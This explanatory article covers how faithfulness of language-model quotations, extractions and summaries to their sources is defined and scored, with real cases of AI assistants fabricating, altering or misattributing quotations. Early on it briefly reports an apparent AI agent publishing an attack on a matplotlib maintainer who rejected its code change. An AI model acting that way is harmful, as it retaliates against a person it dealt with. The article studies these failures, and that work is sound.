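# Faithfulness of language model extractions and explanations to their source text, and how it is scored

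## What it means for generated text to be faithful to a source

A large language model can quote from a document, extract facts from it, summarise it or explain it. In each case the model writes new text, which may alter, add to or misstate the document. Output has source faithfulness if it says only what the source supports, where the source is the text that the model received and that the output is checked against. Output that contradicts the source or cannot be derived from it is unsupported, and is usually called hallucination. Researchers were working on how to distinguish faithful from unsupported output, and how to score the difference, before chatbots became popular.

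Unfaithful text can be as mundane as an invented quotation. On 13 February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica ran a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from what appeared to be an AI agent, and the agent's website then published an attack on him. The story quoted Shambaugh as warning on his blog that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* pointed out that the blog contains no such sentence. Ars Technica pulled the story the same day. Two days later, its editor in chief admitted in *Editor's Note* (2026) to publishing "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool".

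One of the story's two reporters wanted the blogger's exact words. Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, reproduces the reporter's statement, which describes trying to use an experimental AI tool to extract "relevant verbatim source material" from the post. The tool failed because the post discussed harassment, which violated its content policy, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), and the reporter pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. That exchange produced "a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words rather than his actual words". The reporter, ill and in a hurry, put the paraphrase in quotation marks without comparing it with the post.

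In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh had instead guessed that a chatbot made the lines up because the blog blocks AI scrapers and it could not open the page. The reporter's later account is the only first-hand one. If that account is right, the case is more instructive, because the chatbot had the true words in its input and still produced different ones.

Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes a book that still contained 26 faulty quotations after five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. In early 2025 BBC journalists reviewed four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. Nieman Lab reported that 13% of the quotes from BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in the article. Newer models have since replaced those assistants, so the figure does not describe current ones. Ars Technica's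 own response went further than banning machine-written copy. According to zdw's summary of the site's *Our newsroom AI policy* (2026) in *Ars Technica's Newsroom AI Policy*, reporters may not use AI tools to generate, *extract* or summarise material that they then attribute to a named source.

### Writing a passage and pointing to one

A ban on extraction is less excessive than it may look, because a chatbot does not copy text the way a word processor does. Generative extraction means asking a model to write out passages or facts from a source instead of marking their positions in it. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each one, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding procedure picks one of the high-scoring tokens. The source affects those scores, usually strongly, but the token picked does not have to be the next one in the source. A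 quotation of 200 tokens therefore involves 200 choices. If each choice had a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole quotation would have only about an 82% chance of being right.

A span selector, by contrast, returns the start and end positions of a continuous stretch of text, called a span, and ordinary software then copies out the characters in between. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, trained a small classifier to select spans that answer questions from research papers. It reads the question together with a passage, labels each token as evidence or not, and joins the labelled tokens into spans. Such a system cannot misquote, because the software copies the text directly, but it can select the wrong text. The classifier's agreement with human annotators about which words mattered was 53.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, the best result of any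 system in the comparison.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, draw the same distinction. A non-generative step outputs only unmodified spans of its input, while a generative step may modify the input or introduce new information. A chatbot told to quote word for word is still performing a generative step. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, attribute the difference to architecture. Encoder models can label each token they read, whereas generative models "have no explicit mechanism to refer to their input" and can only write text that may or may not match it. In practice, they tend to correct typos, capitalization and even factual mistakes. One test sentence contained the place name "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen, and the model returned "Saint-Gaudens". A reader would not mind the change, but an exact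 string search for the extracted name would find nothing.

*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce specified passages from contracts, scientific articles and computer code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best overall of the three models tested through commercial services, was exact on 56% of the contract tasks, 77% of the literature tasks and 97% of the code tasks. The other two were small, cheap models from OpenAI and Google, so the results do not cover those companies' strongest systems. Not every failure was a misquotation, because an extract that started or stopped in the wrong place also failed, and the contract tasks also required the model to find the right clauses and put them into a structured format. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 16% to 96% on contracts after fine-tuning on examples of the task, which suggests that much of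 the difficulty was in understanding what the task required.

Some of the errors were real copying mistakes, though, and Zhang and colleagues showed where they occur by computing a margin for each token x of the source passage, Δ = o[x] − max o[v], where o[x] is the model's score for x and the maximum is over every other token v. The margin is large for most correctly copied tokens, and errors cluster where it is close to zero. Just below zero, the model substitutes another token, and just above zero, it may continue past where the quotation should have ended.

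*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) partly explains why slips so often read as good prose. The paper studies attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Some heads copy token by token, while others carry over the meaning of a whole word, and the two sets work in parallel. When the researchers disabled 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b, a small model, and prompted it to repeat a sentence, the model kept the gist but dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". Because the researchers deliberately damaged an old model, the result is not evidence about what happened inside ChatGPT that February. It does show that a model can lose the wording of a text while keeping most of its sense, and such a paraphrase is hard to spot without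 the original.

Engineers can partly close the gap. Semin and colleagues constrain the decoder so that once the model begins a quotation, it can generate only tokens that occur in the source. After the first token, it can generate only tokens that continue the source from that point, or a closing quotation mark. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) describes a simpler method: number the sentences and have the model return the numbers. This works only when whole sentences are enough. Constrained decoding requires access to the model that users of commercial interfaces don't have. Anyone who pastes a text into a chatbot has neither safeguard and has to check the output afterwards.

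### Faithful, true and convincing

What a check should look for depends on whether it is meant to measure faithfulness or factuality. Source faithfulness depends only on how the generated text relates to its source, while factuality is agreement with the world, whatever the source says. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) make this distinction in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, but they note that some researchers take the source itself as the standard of fact, which gives the two terms the same meaning. A "factuality score" in the literature may therefore measure either property.

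In one of their examples, a news article reports that the United States approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary gives the year as 2021. The summary is both unfaithful and false. If the article itself had misprinted the year as 2021, a summary that repeated the error would be faithful but false. Changing the year to 2019 without saying so would make the summary true but unfaithful, and would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the article said. The helpful corrections that Semin and colleagues describe are of this kind. Whether they do harm depends on the use. They may help a student of vaccines, but they won't help a lawyer quoting a contract.

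Two more properties matter when the output explains the model's own answer. An explanation has model faithfulness if it correctly reports what led the model to its answer. Its plausibility is how convincing people find it. Suppose a model answers a medical question and gives one sentence of the source as its rationale, the part of the input it presents as its reason. The sentence may support the answer and persuade a doctor, even though the model drew the answer from similar studies in its training data and would have given it without the sentence. The explanation is then plausible and faithful to the source, but unfaithful to the model. An explanation can also be plausible but unfaithful to both the source and the model, and Recski and colleagues warn that intuitive but wrong self-explanations lead users to trust a model too much.

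### An invented trial report

Real cases are long and their details are contentious, so a short example source is easier to follow: "The trial enrolled 120 adults. The drug did not reduce mortality in older patients. Two participants withdrew because of nausea." A model asked what the trial found might write any of four things.

- Output A: "The drug did not reduce mortality in older patients."
- Output B: "The drug did reduce mortality in older patients."
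- Output C: "Death rates in older patients were unchanged."
- Output D: "Nausea is a common side effect of many medicines."

Output A is a verbatim match, meaning it agrees with the source character for character. Output B drops one of the source's nine words, which reverses the finding. B's remaining words all appear in the source in the same order. A method that only counts shared words will therefore rate B almost as highly as A and far above C, which shares only "in older patients", even though B is a much worse error than C.

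Output C is harder to judge. "Did not reduce" is compatible with either no change or a rise in deaths, and C states the first as a result. A source entails a claim when a reader who accepts the source must also accept the claim, so this source does not entail C. People who write trial reports may often mean "no difference" when they write "did not reduce", but a reader who interprets the phrase that way is supplying a convention that the source does not state.

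Output D is true, and the source mentions nausea, but D is not faithful to the source because two withdrawals from one trial do not support a claim about many medicines.

Span selection can also misrepresent the same three sentences. A selector might return "reduce mortality in older patients", which is an exact, unbroken quote from the source, but a reader who saw only that span would conclude the opposite of what the trial found.

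### From comparison to score

Methods for scoring source faithfulness range from a plain string search to a second language model acting as judge. They share four steps: choosing the unit to check, finding the part of the source relevant to it, deciding whether that part supports it, and combining the results.

Faithfulness can be judged for a span, a claim or the whole response, where a claim is one statement in the output that a reader can check on its own. The choice matters when a sentence contains more than one claim. Metropolitansky and Larson use the example "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare", which they divide into the acquisitions and their purpose. A source might confirm the acquisitions but not mention the purpose. A checker that judges the sentence as a whole has to label it supported or unsupported, and if it chooses unsupported,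 the output gets no credit for the acquisitions.

Finding the relevant part of the source is easy when the source is three sentences about a drug, but harder when it is a book. Metropolitansky and Larson tested their method on summaries of 22 books averaging 118,000 tokens. The method numbers the source sentences and has a language model pick the numbers of those strongly relevant to the claim. The software discards any number that does not exist, so the model cannot invent evidence. But the model can miss evidence, and the checker will then mark a supported claim as unsupported. Evidence may also be scattered. If a claim mentions two acquisitions that the book describes fifty pages apart, neither passage supports the claim alone, but together they do. Some sentences also depend on context, and "He served as its CEO" is not usable as evidence until the person and the company have been identified.

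The methods differ most in the next step, the verdict. A string search accepts A and rejects C, but it would also reject every accurate paraphrase. A detector is a trained classifier or a prompted model that labels output as supported or unsupported. It can in principle accept a paraphrase, and its verdict on C will depend on how strict its standard is. Metropolitansky and Larson use a strict one, under which a claim is "fully supported" only if the source strongly implies all of it, so that a careful reader would naturally infer it without assumptions or outside knowledge. C fails this standard and falls into the same category as B and D, although B contradicts the source and D goes beyond it. Metropolitansky and Larson keep a third verdict, "inconclusive", for sources that are ambiguous or in conflict.

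The last step is to turn the verdicts into a score. Suppose a response consists of outputs A, B, C and D. The share of supported claims is one in four, or 25%. A more lenient judge who accepts C would make it 50%. A rule that passes a response only if every claim is supported gives zero in both cases. Two published scores for the same text can therefore differ this much without either team having made a mistake. The share of supported claims also treats all claims as equally important. A response that gets the enrolment and withdrawals right but wrongly reports that the drug reduced mortality scores 67%, even though its one error is in the finding a doctor would act on.

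## Which outputs count as unsupported

Accepting output C, the statement that death rates were unchanged, raised the score of the four trial statements from 25% to 50%. A faithfulness score therefore depends on which statements count as errors, and researchers have decided this differently.

Researchers commonly divide errors into intrinsic ones, which distort information in the source, and extrinsic ones, which add information the source does not contain. Output B contains an intrinsic error because it changes "did not reduce" to "did reduce". Output D contains an extrinsic error because it adds that nausea is a side effect of many medicines. That addition is true, and researchers disagree about whether true additions should count as errors.

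Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, defined the two types, intrinsic and extrinsic, and counted them. One of their articles was about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, whose main rival was likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan. One summarisation system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office, but does not suggest that he had held it. Another system called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because no Nigel appears in the article. A third system dated the election to 2016. This addition is also extrinsic because the article does not give the year, even though 2016 is correct.

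For the main experiment, the researchers drew 500 BBC articles from XSum, a dataset that pairs each article with a one-sentence summary written by a person. Four systems each wrote a one-sentence summary of every article, which gave five summaries per article including the human one. Three trained annotators compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article, marked any words that the article did not support, and labelled each marked span as intrinsic or extrinsic. They were strictly instructed to ignore the quality of the summary. A summary counted as unfaithful if all three annotators had marked at least one word in it.

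Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of summaries were unfaithful by this standard, 63% to 72% contained extrinsic errors, and 17% to 20% contained intrinsic errors. Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the unfaithful summaries were true anyway. The researchers concluded that over 90% of the extrinsic additions were wrong.

Those systems are obsolete, and their rates don't apply to current models. The dataset was also partly responsible for the result, because 77% of the human-written summaries were unfaithful too. Each XSum summary is the sentence a BBC journalist wrote to introduce the article. It often contains names and dates that appear nowhere else in the article, and a system trained on about 204,000 such pairs learns to write similar sentences. The intrinsic errors are better evidence against the systems, since the journalists made them in only 7% of summaries.

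The 90% figure also depends on scoring whole summaries. In the second round, a summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed that everything in it was true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, scored smaller units on the same dataset. They labelled each of the 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries by BART, then one of the best systems. The source supported 67.7% of these, and 1.9% were intrinsic errors. The rest were unsupported additions, with 15.5% true and 14.8% not factual, so just over half of the additions were true.

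BART was a stronger system than the earlier four, which may explain some of the difference, but the different counting methods also explain some of it. If a summary adds a correct year and a wrong surname, Maynez and colleagues count one erroneous summary, while Cao and colleagues count one true addition and one false one. Cao and colleagues also cite 64.1% as the share of one earlier system's summaries that contained hallucinations, but that was the share with extrinsic errors. The share with any hallucination was 73.1%.

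### The "according to" test

The labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are useful only after someone has decided that a statement is unsupported. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test for making that decision, called Attributable to Identified Sources. The annotator puts "According to the source" in front of the statement and judges whether the result is accurate.

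In the formal version, a statement *s* made at time *t* is attributable to a set of source passages *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, "with a chosen level of confidence", the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The time matters because some statements, such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", become true only on a certain date. The statement must also make sense on its own. If a user asks how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out and a chatbot answers "25 years old", the annotator has to expand the answer to "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released" and check that sentence against *P*.

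Annotators first see the output with any earlier conversation but without the source, and decide whether they can understand it. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source at this step was crucial, because people otherwise tend to use it to make sense of an unclear sentence. The annotators then see the source and decide whether it supports *all* of the information in the output. They must judge this strictly, without assumptions beyond the text. The whole output fails if any part of it is unsupported, including when the wording is misleading, important context is missing or a detail is slightly changed.

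Output A easily passes the attribution step because, according to the trial report, the drug did not reduce mortality in older patients. But it might fail before reaching that step, because an annotator who has not seen the source cannot know which drug "the drug" is. The researchers list phrases of this kind among the causes of ambiguity. A perfect quotation can therefore lose marks in a human evaluation for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

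B fails because the report gives the opposite finding. D also fails, even though "Nausea is a common side effect of many medicines" is true, because adding "According to the trial report" turns it into a false claim about what the report contains.

C is still hard to classify. A strict annotator rejects it, but a casual reader might well accept "According to the trial report, death rates in older patients were unchanged", and the definition lets whoever runs the evaluation decide how much confidence is required. It is also unclear which type of error C would be. It distorts "did not reduce", but it could equally be said to add the information that deaths did not rise.

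### Finer labels for extracted facts

A yes-or-no verdict is of limited use to an engineer who has to repair an extraction system, because a lost condition and an invented fact need different repairs. Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas*, faced this problem with TRACE-KG, a system that uses a language model to turn documents into a knowledge graph. Such a graph is a network of facts, each consisting of a head, a relation and a tail. The trial report might yield "drug", "did not reduce" and "mortality in older patients". TRACE-KG links every fact to the passage it came from, so a person can compare the two. The researchers gave each part of a fact one of four labels:

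- **Fully grounded**: the passage supports the part explicitly and accurately.
- **Over-generalised**: the part is correct, but broader or less specific than the passage.
- **Distorted**: the content is in the passage, but its meaning has changed, for example because a condition is missing.
- **Hallucinated**: the passage contains no basis for the part.

"Hallucinated" is narrower here than in most of the literature, where it would also cover distortion.

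The audit used GPT-5 as the underlying model and 375 statements derived from 25 articles. A language model judged whether the relevant part of the graph supported each statement. The researchers then sampled 32 facts from checks that succeeded and 32 from checks that failed, and inspected the three parts of each fact by hand.

| Parts of facts from | Fully grounded | Over-generalised | Distorted | Hallucinated |
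|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful checks (96 parts) | 88 (91.7%) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Failed checks (96 parts) | 77 (80.2%) | 9 | 6 | 4 (4.2%) |

Only 4 of the 27 imperfect parts were inventions, so a checker that looked only for made-up content would have missed the other 23. In the failed group, 23 of 32 relations were fully grounded, compared with 27 of 32 heads and 27 of 32 tails. Relations are probably harder to ground because they have to condense the meaning of a sentence into a few words, while names are easy to copy.

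The percentages measure the accuracy of individual parts, so they overstate how many whole facts are accurate. The 19 imperfect parts in the failed group are spread across between 9 and 19 of the 32 facts, and a fact with a distorted relation is wrong even if its head and tail are accurate. The audit was also small, and the system's own developers carried it out. I trust the order of the categories more than the exact rates.

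The labels do not rank errors by harm either. Output D would be "hallucinated" and output B merely "distorted", although B could mislead a doctor and D could not. "Over-generalised" also covers both statements that the source entails and statements that it does not. The source entails "The trial enrolled adults", which is only less specific. It does not entail "The drug did not reduce mortality", because the drug might have helped younger patients. One annotator could call the second statement over-generalised, and another could call it distorted because it omits "in older patients".

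Abolhasani and colleagues found some evidence that such qualifiers matter. When they removed the component that records the conditions under which a fact holds, the share of successful checks fell from 91.4% to 82.4%. Removing any of the other three components they tested made less difference.

### Fabricated, altered and misattributed quotations

Quotation marks add the further claim that a particular person used exactly these words. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied how AI assistants handle quotations. The companion guide to their study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (EBU, 2025), distinguishes several ways of getting a quotation wrong.

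A fabricated quotation is a complete invention. Google's Gemini wrote that Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, "is described as" Putin's bridgehead in the EU, a phrase not in the source it cited. An altered quotation partly matches what somebody said. A misattributed quotation names the wrong speaker or describes the speaker misleadingly. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling the Ukraine minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the cited source correctly attributes those words to the economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. The guide also counts it as a fault when an assistant copies someone's words without quotation marks.

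In the main study, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. Their journalists compared the answers with the cited sources. Of 1,053 responses that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant quotation problems, meaning ones that could materially mislead a reader. Copilot had the lowest rate, at 4% of 190 responses, and Gemini the highest, at 20% of 290. The totals imply a combined rate of roughly one in ten for ChatGPT and Perplexity.

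These figures are shares of responses, so a response with one bad quotation out of six counts the same as a response whose only quotation is bad. The 12% is therefore not comparable with the 13% of individual quotations that the BBC found faulty in its earlier study. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since the same report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. But anyone can check a quotation against its source, which makes this one of the less subjective parts of the study.

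Perplexity's answer to a question about the Birmingham refuse collectors' strike is an example of alteration. Under the heading "Key Quotes", it quoted Sharon Graham, general secretary of the Unite union, as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" of up to £8,000 "without any compensation". In the BBC article it cited, Graham said that "our members can't afford to have savage pay cuts" of up to that amount "with no mitigation".

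The speaker, the sum and the general complaint are correct, but near-synonyms replace nearly everything else: "savage" became "drastic", "cuts" became "reductions" and "can't afford" became "cannot withstand". Most of these changes only make the union leader sound more formal. The swap between "mitigation" and "compensation" could mislead readers about what the union wanted, because mitigation could include retraining or a slower phase-in, while compensation normally means money.

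The sentence would be an acceptable paraphrase if "mitigation" were restored and the quotation marks removed, and it could then be introduced with "According to the BBC, Graham said that ...". As a direct quotation, it fails if even one word differs from the source. The same answer contained two more quotations, attributed to Unite and to Birmingham City Council, that the evaluators could not find in the cited sources and that appear to be invented.

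Some alterations may begin in the news coverage an assistant draws on. ChatGPT quoted the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, as describing US tariffs as a "stupid trade war". Trudeau said "It's a very stupid thing to do", but Radio-Canada's evaluator noted that several news outlets had reported him as denouncing a "stupid" trade war. An assistant that merges a journalist's paraphrase with a speaker's adjective produces a familiar-sounding but inaccurate quotation.

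The study is now well over a year old, and companies have since replaced the models it tested. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results. The best indication of a trend is the BBC's comparison of its own two rounds, six months apart. The share of responses with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. Current assistants may well have improved further, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

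### Cases on which careful readers disagree

An invented quotation is clearly unsupported, but statements that need some help from the reader are harder to classify. Most often, the reader has to make an inference. A source that gives Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968 supports the statement that he was 25 when it came out, although the number 25 is not in the source. Rashkin and colleagues allow such arithmetic. In their harder example, a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the output gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions.

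Other inferences are invalid because they treat the lack of any mention of an event as a denial that it happened. Perplexity found nothing about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute in a Georgian broadcaster's material, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge", the broadcaster's site, Musk had not made one. The words "according to" evidently don't guarantee that the source supports a claim, so somebody still has to check it.

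Background knowledge is harder to judge because readers differ in how much they have. If an article mentions Barack Obama and, separately, the office of the President of the United States, a journalist may automatically write "President Obama". Maynez and colleagues treat this as an intrinsic error because the article never connects the person with the office. Under Rashkin and colleagues' definition, the phrase would be supported only if a "generic hearer" knew who Obama is, and they acknowledge that real annotators bring their own cultural background and expertise to the task.

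Whether a corrected typing error counts as unsupported depends on the purpose of the output. Language models tend to tidy up what they copy. This does little harm in a summary, where the corrected sentence usually passes the "according to" test, but it is a defect in a quotation, since the EBU's guide requires the exact words in the same order. Tidying can also become rewriting, as in Gemini's version of a line from a French satirical radio programme. The broadcaster's transcript has "c'était pas", which is colloquial French for "it wasn't". Gemini wrote "ce n'est pas", with the full negation and in the present tense, and added "non, non". A scorer who accepts the corrected grammar must still decide whether to accept the changed tense and the extra words. Anyone who sets up automatic matching of quotations must also choose which differences to ignore.

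Dropping a qualifier, such as "in older patients" from the trial's finding, can make a correct statement false. Adding words can do the same by extending a statement to more than the source covers. ChatGPT wrote that there had been only seven cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe", when seven was the figure for the UK alone. I see little reason to excuse either error if the lost or added words change who or what the claim is about.

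Quotation out of context is the reverse of the Birmingham example, because accurately quoted words give a false impression. One case is the exact span "reduce mortality in older patients" from the three-sentence trial report. In another, Copilot presented as fact that NATO membership offers "the best security guarantees in modern history", which the politician Alexandr Vondra had said in a Czech Radio interview. The claim could be correctly attributed to Vondra, but not to Czech Radio. When a source reports what other people think, an annotator has to check who made the statement as well as whether the words appear in the source.

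To measure annotator agreement, Cao and colleagues had more than one person label 800 names, dates and numbers. The kappa was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Such items are easy to judge, since a date is usually either in the article or not. Rashkin and colleagues, who judged whole outputs, report moderate to high agreement. Their nine full-time annotators had first completed a pilot with written justifications, and the researchers had settled difficult cases and added recurring ones to the guidelines. High agreement after such training shows that people can learn a rule, but untrained readers might have drawn the line elsewhere.

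In the older study by Maynez and colleagues, counting summaries on which the annotators disagreed would apparently raise the share of unfaithful summaries from 77% to 93%. The published rates imply that all three annotators marked the same word, as the study required, in about 1,530 of the 2,000 machine-written summaries. But 1,869 summaries went on to the second round because they had at least one marked error. The annotators apparently disagreed on the other 340 or so.

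Rashkin and colleagues instead use the majority verdict of five annotators. If three of the five reject output C, it fails under their rule, but it would pass under a rule that required all five to reject it. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that later researchers separate unanimous cases from ambiguous ones. That seems right to me, because a single verdict on C hides the annotators' disagreement, which is the most useful thing they have to report.

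### Strict and lenient rules

The main argument for leniency is that good summaries often include information that their sources lack. Maynez and colleagues would accept an addition that improves the summary and is true given the document and relevant background knowledge. They point out that a good sports report draws on an understanding of the game. Cao and colleagues give the example of an article that refers only to "Mr Juncker". A summary that calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" helps readers identify him. Penalising the added title rewards systems for copying their sources, even when readers then have to work out missing details themselves.

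However, readers cannot tell from the sentence whether an addition is true. In Cao and colleagues' data, an added name or number was about as likely to be false as true. More knowledgeable models presumably get more of their additions right, which strengthens the case for leniency but also makes the remaining errors harder to notice, because readers get used to trusting the additions.

A lenient rule is also harder to apply than a strict one, because the scorer has to look for evidence outside the source. Cao and colleagues labelled an addition as non-factual if an online search could neither prove nor disprove it, so true additions that were too obscure to verify counted as errors. Rashkin and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving factuality and the reliability of the source to separate measures.

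The case for the strict rule is strongest when a model attributes a statement to a source. ChatGPT described Donald Trump's method of calculating tariffs as "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Many economists might agree with the description, but even a true statement is unsupported if the source it is attributed to didn't make it.

I think the strict rule is better for measurement, even for people who want lenient results. A scorer who first records whether the source supports each statement, and then whether the unsupported ones are true, can calculate both the strict and lenient scores, but the strict score can't be recovered from labels that are only "acceptable" or "unacceptable". FaithBench, a later benchmark, has a separate label for harmless additions. With separate labels, people can decide how to treat true additions for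 each use.

### Why omission is a separate score

Both rules apply only to what the output contains, so neither can detect omissions. When asked about the recovery of the sunken yacht *Bayesian*, Copilot did not mention that a diver had died during preparations or that the accident had delayed the work considerably. An answer can leave out facts like these even when every sentence in it is true. The EBU study therefore scores missing context separately from accuracy. It found significant problems with context in 14% of responses and with accuracy in 20%.

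The two scores need different denominators. For unsupported output, the scorer checks which statements in the response the source supports. For omission, the scorer must list what the response should have contained, which depends on the question, the reader and the length allowed. A one-sentence summary of a long article should omit almost everything in it. Combining the two scores would also hide a trade-off, because a system can avoid unsupported statements by saying very little. Output A on its own scores 100% for source faithfulness, though it leaves out the trial's size and the withdrawals.

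Omissions can't be separated from unsupported claims when an omission changes the meaning of what remains. ChatGPT wrote that of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. According to the cited source, only 29 of the 219 had enough data for a judgement, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader of ChatGPT's sentence would conclude that climate change made about 11% of the events worse, but the share was 86% among the events that scientists could assess.

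The EBU's guide classifies this as an omission because the figure of 29 is missing. Annotators following Rashkin and colleagues' instructions would have to mark the sentence unsupported, since missing important context is one of the grounds for failing a sentence. A program that only checked whether 219 and 25 appear in the source would find both.

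## Checking that extracted words appear in the source

Searching the source text is a good test of a quotation, which is supposed to consist of words from the source, even though searching an article for the numbers 219 and 25 is a poor test of a claim. The search needs no second model, takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time. The hard part is deciding which differences to ignore. A checker that ignores none will reject accurate quotations over a stray space, but each difference it ignores also lets some incorrect quotations pass.

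### From exact search to assembled fragments

An exact substring search checks whether the quotation appears as an unbroken run of characters in the source. In the invented trial report, it finds output A, "The drug did not reduce mortality in older patients", and rejects output B, which lacks the "not". It seldom accepts a false quotation, but it ignores word boundaries, so "effective in older patients" matches a text that says "ineffective in older patients". Requiring the match to start and end at word boundaries prevents this error.

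Wrong rejections are much more common. Suppose the trial report is a PDF in which a line ends halfway through "mortality". Software will extract the word as "mor-", a line break and "tality", but a model will write "mortality", so the search will not find output A in the source. Bold type, curly quotation marks and double spaces can have the same effect. Most checkers therefore normalise both texts, which means rewriting them by the same rules before comparing them.

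Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) give unusually explicit rules for checking quotations in *GRACE*, a dataset of 1,915 questions and answers about Canadian federal statutes. Language models wrote the questions and answers, and the researchers wanted to keep only those whose quotations came from the statute. Their software sorts each quotation into one of six tiers. The table applies these tiers to the trial report.

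| Tier | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Matches a stretch of the source byte for byte | "The drug did not reduce mortality in older patients." |
| Normalised | Matches after collapsing spaces and removing Markdown emphasis | The same sentence with two spaces after "drug" |
| Cleaned | Matches after also removing quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation | "The drug did not reduce mortality." |
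| Assembled | Consists of separate fragments that all occur verbatim | "The trial enrolled 120 adults. Two participants withdrew because of nausea." |
| Partial | At least half of the fragments occur | "The trial enrolled 120 adults. Nobody withdrew." |
| Unsupported | Fits none of the other tiers | "Death rates in older patients were unchanged." |

Xu and colleagues discard any question with a partial or unsupported quotation and accept the rest. In the "cleaned" example, the quotation ends with a full stop after "mortality", but the source sentence continues with "in older patients". If the software ignores final punctuation, the shortened sentence matches the source, even though it makes a finding about older patients appear to apply to everyone.

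Other common normalisations can erase differences in meaning. Converting everything to lower case makes "US" identical to "us", and stripping punctuation from the start of each word turns "-5 °C" into "5 °C". Neither matters much in a news summary, but losing the minus sign could matter a great deal in a datasheet.

The "assembled" tier exists because of how lawyers quote. Canada's act on home purchases by foreigners defines "non-Canadian" in opening words followed by lettered paragraphs. Someone who needs only paragraph (b) quotes the opening words and then (b), and leaves out (a). Xu and colleagues found that the model answering their questions often did this, and a plain substring search would have counted these quotations as fabricated.

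The published rule for this tier sets no order or minimum length for the fragments, which makes it very permissive. Output B joins two fragments that occur verbatim in the source, "The drug did" and "reduce mortality in older patients", so a checker that splits B between them will accept it. A checker that can split anywhere, even into single words, will accept any sentence that uses only words from the source.

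When a quotation marks its omissions with ellipses, the usual procedure splits it at each ellipsis, finds the first fragment, and looks for each later fragment only in the text after the previous one. This rejects "because of nausea ... in older patients" because the fragments are in the wrong order. It accepts "older patients ... withdrew because of nausea", although the report does not give the age of the people who withdrew. It also accepts "The drug did ... reduce mortality in older patients". A minimum fragment length and a maximum gap would stop some of these splices, but not the last one, which omits only one word. Catching it requires checking the omitted text.

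### Edit distance and its thresholds

Fuzzy matching drops the requirement that every character agree, and measures how far apart two strings are. The most common measure, the Levenshtein distance *d*, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer string gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

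similarity = 1 − *d* / max(length of *a*, length of *b*)

Output A has 52 characters, including spaces and the full stop. Output B has 48, because it lacks the word "not" and one space. Four deletions turn A into B, so their similarity is 1 − 4/52 = 0.92.

A variant counts only insertions and deletions, divides that count by the combined length of the two strings, and subtracts the result from 1. For A and B this gives 1 − 4/100 = 0.96. An equivalent formula is 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of characters the strings share in the same order and *T* is their combined length. Here that is 2 × 48/100. Either way, B easily passes a threshold of 80%, even though its meaning is reversed.

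Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. In the earlier place name example, the source had "Saint - Gaudens" (15 characters) and the model wrote "Saint-Gaudens" (13 characters). The edit similarity is 0.87 and the insert-delete ratio is 0.93, both lower than for B. Any threshold that accepts this harmless change will also accept the reversed trial result.

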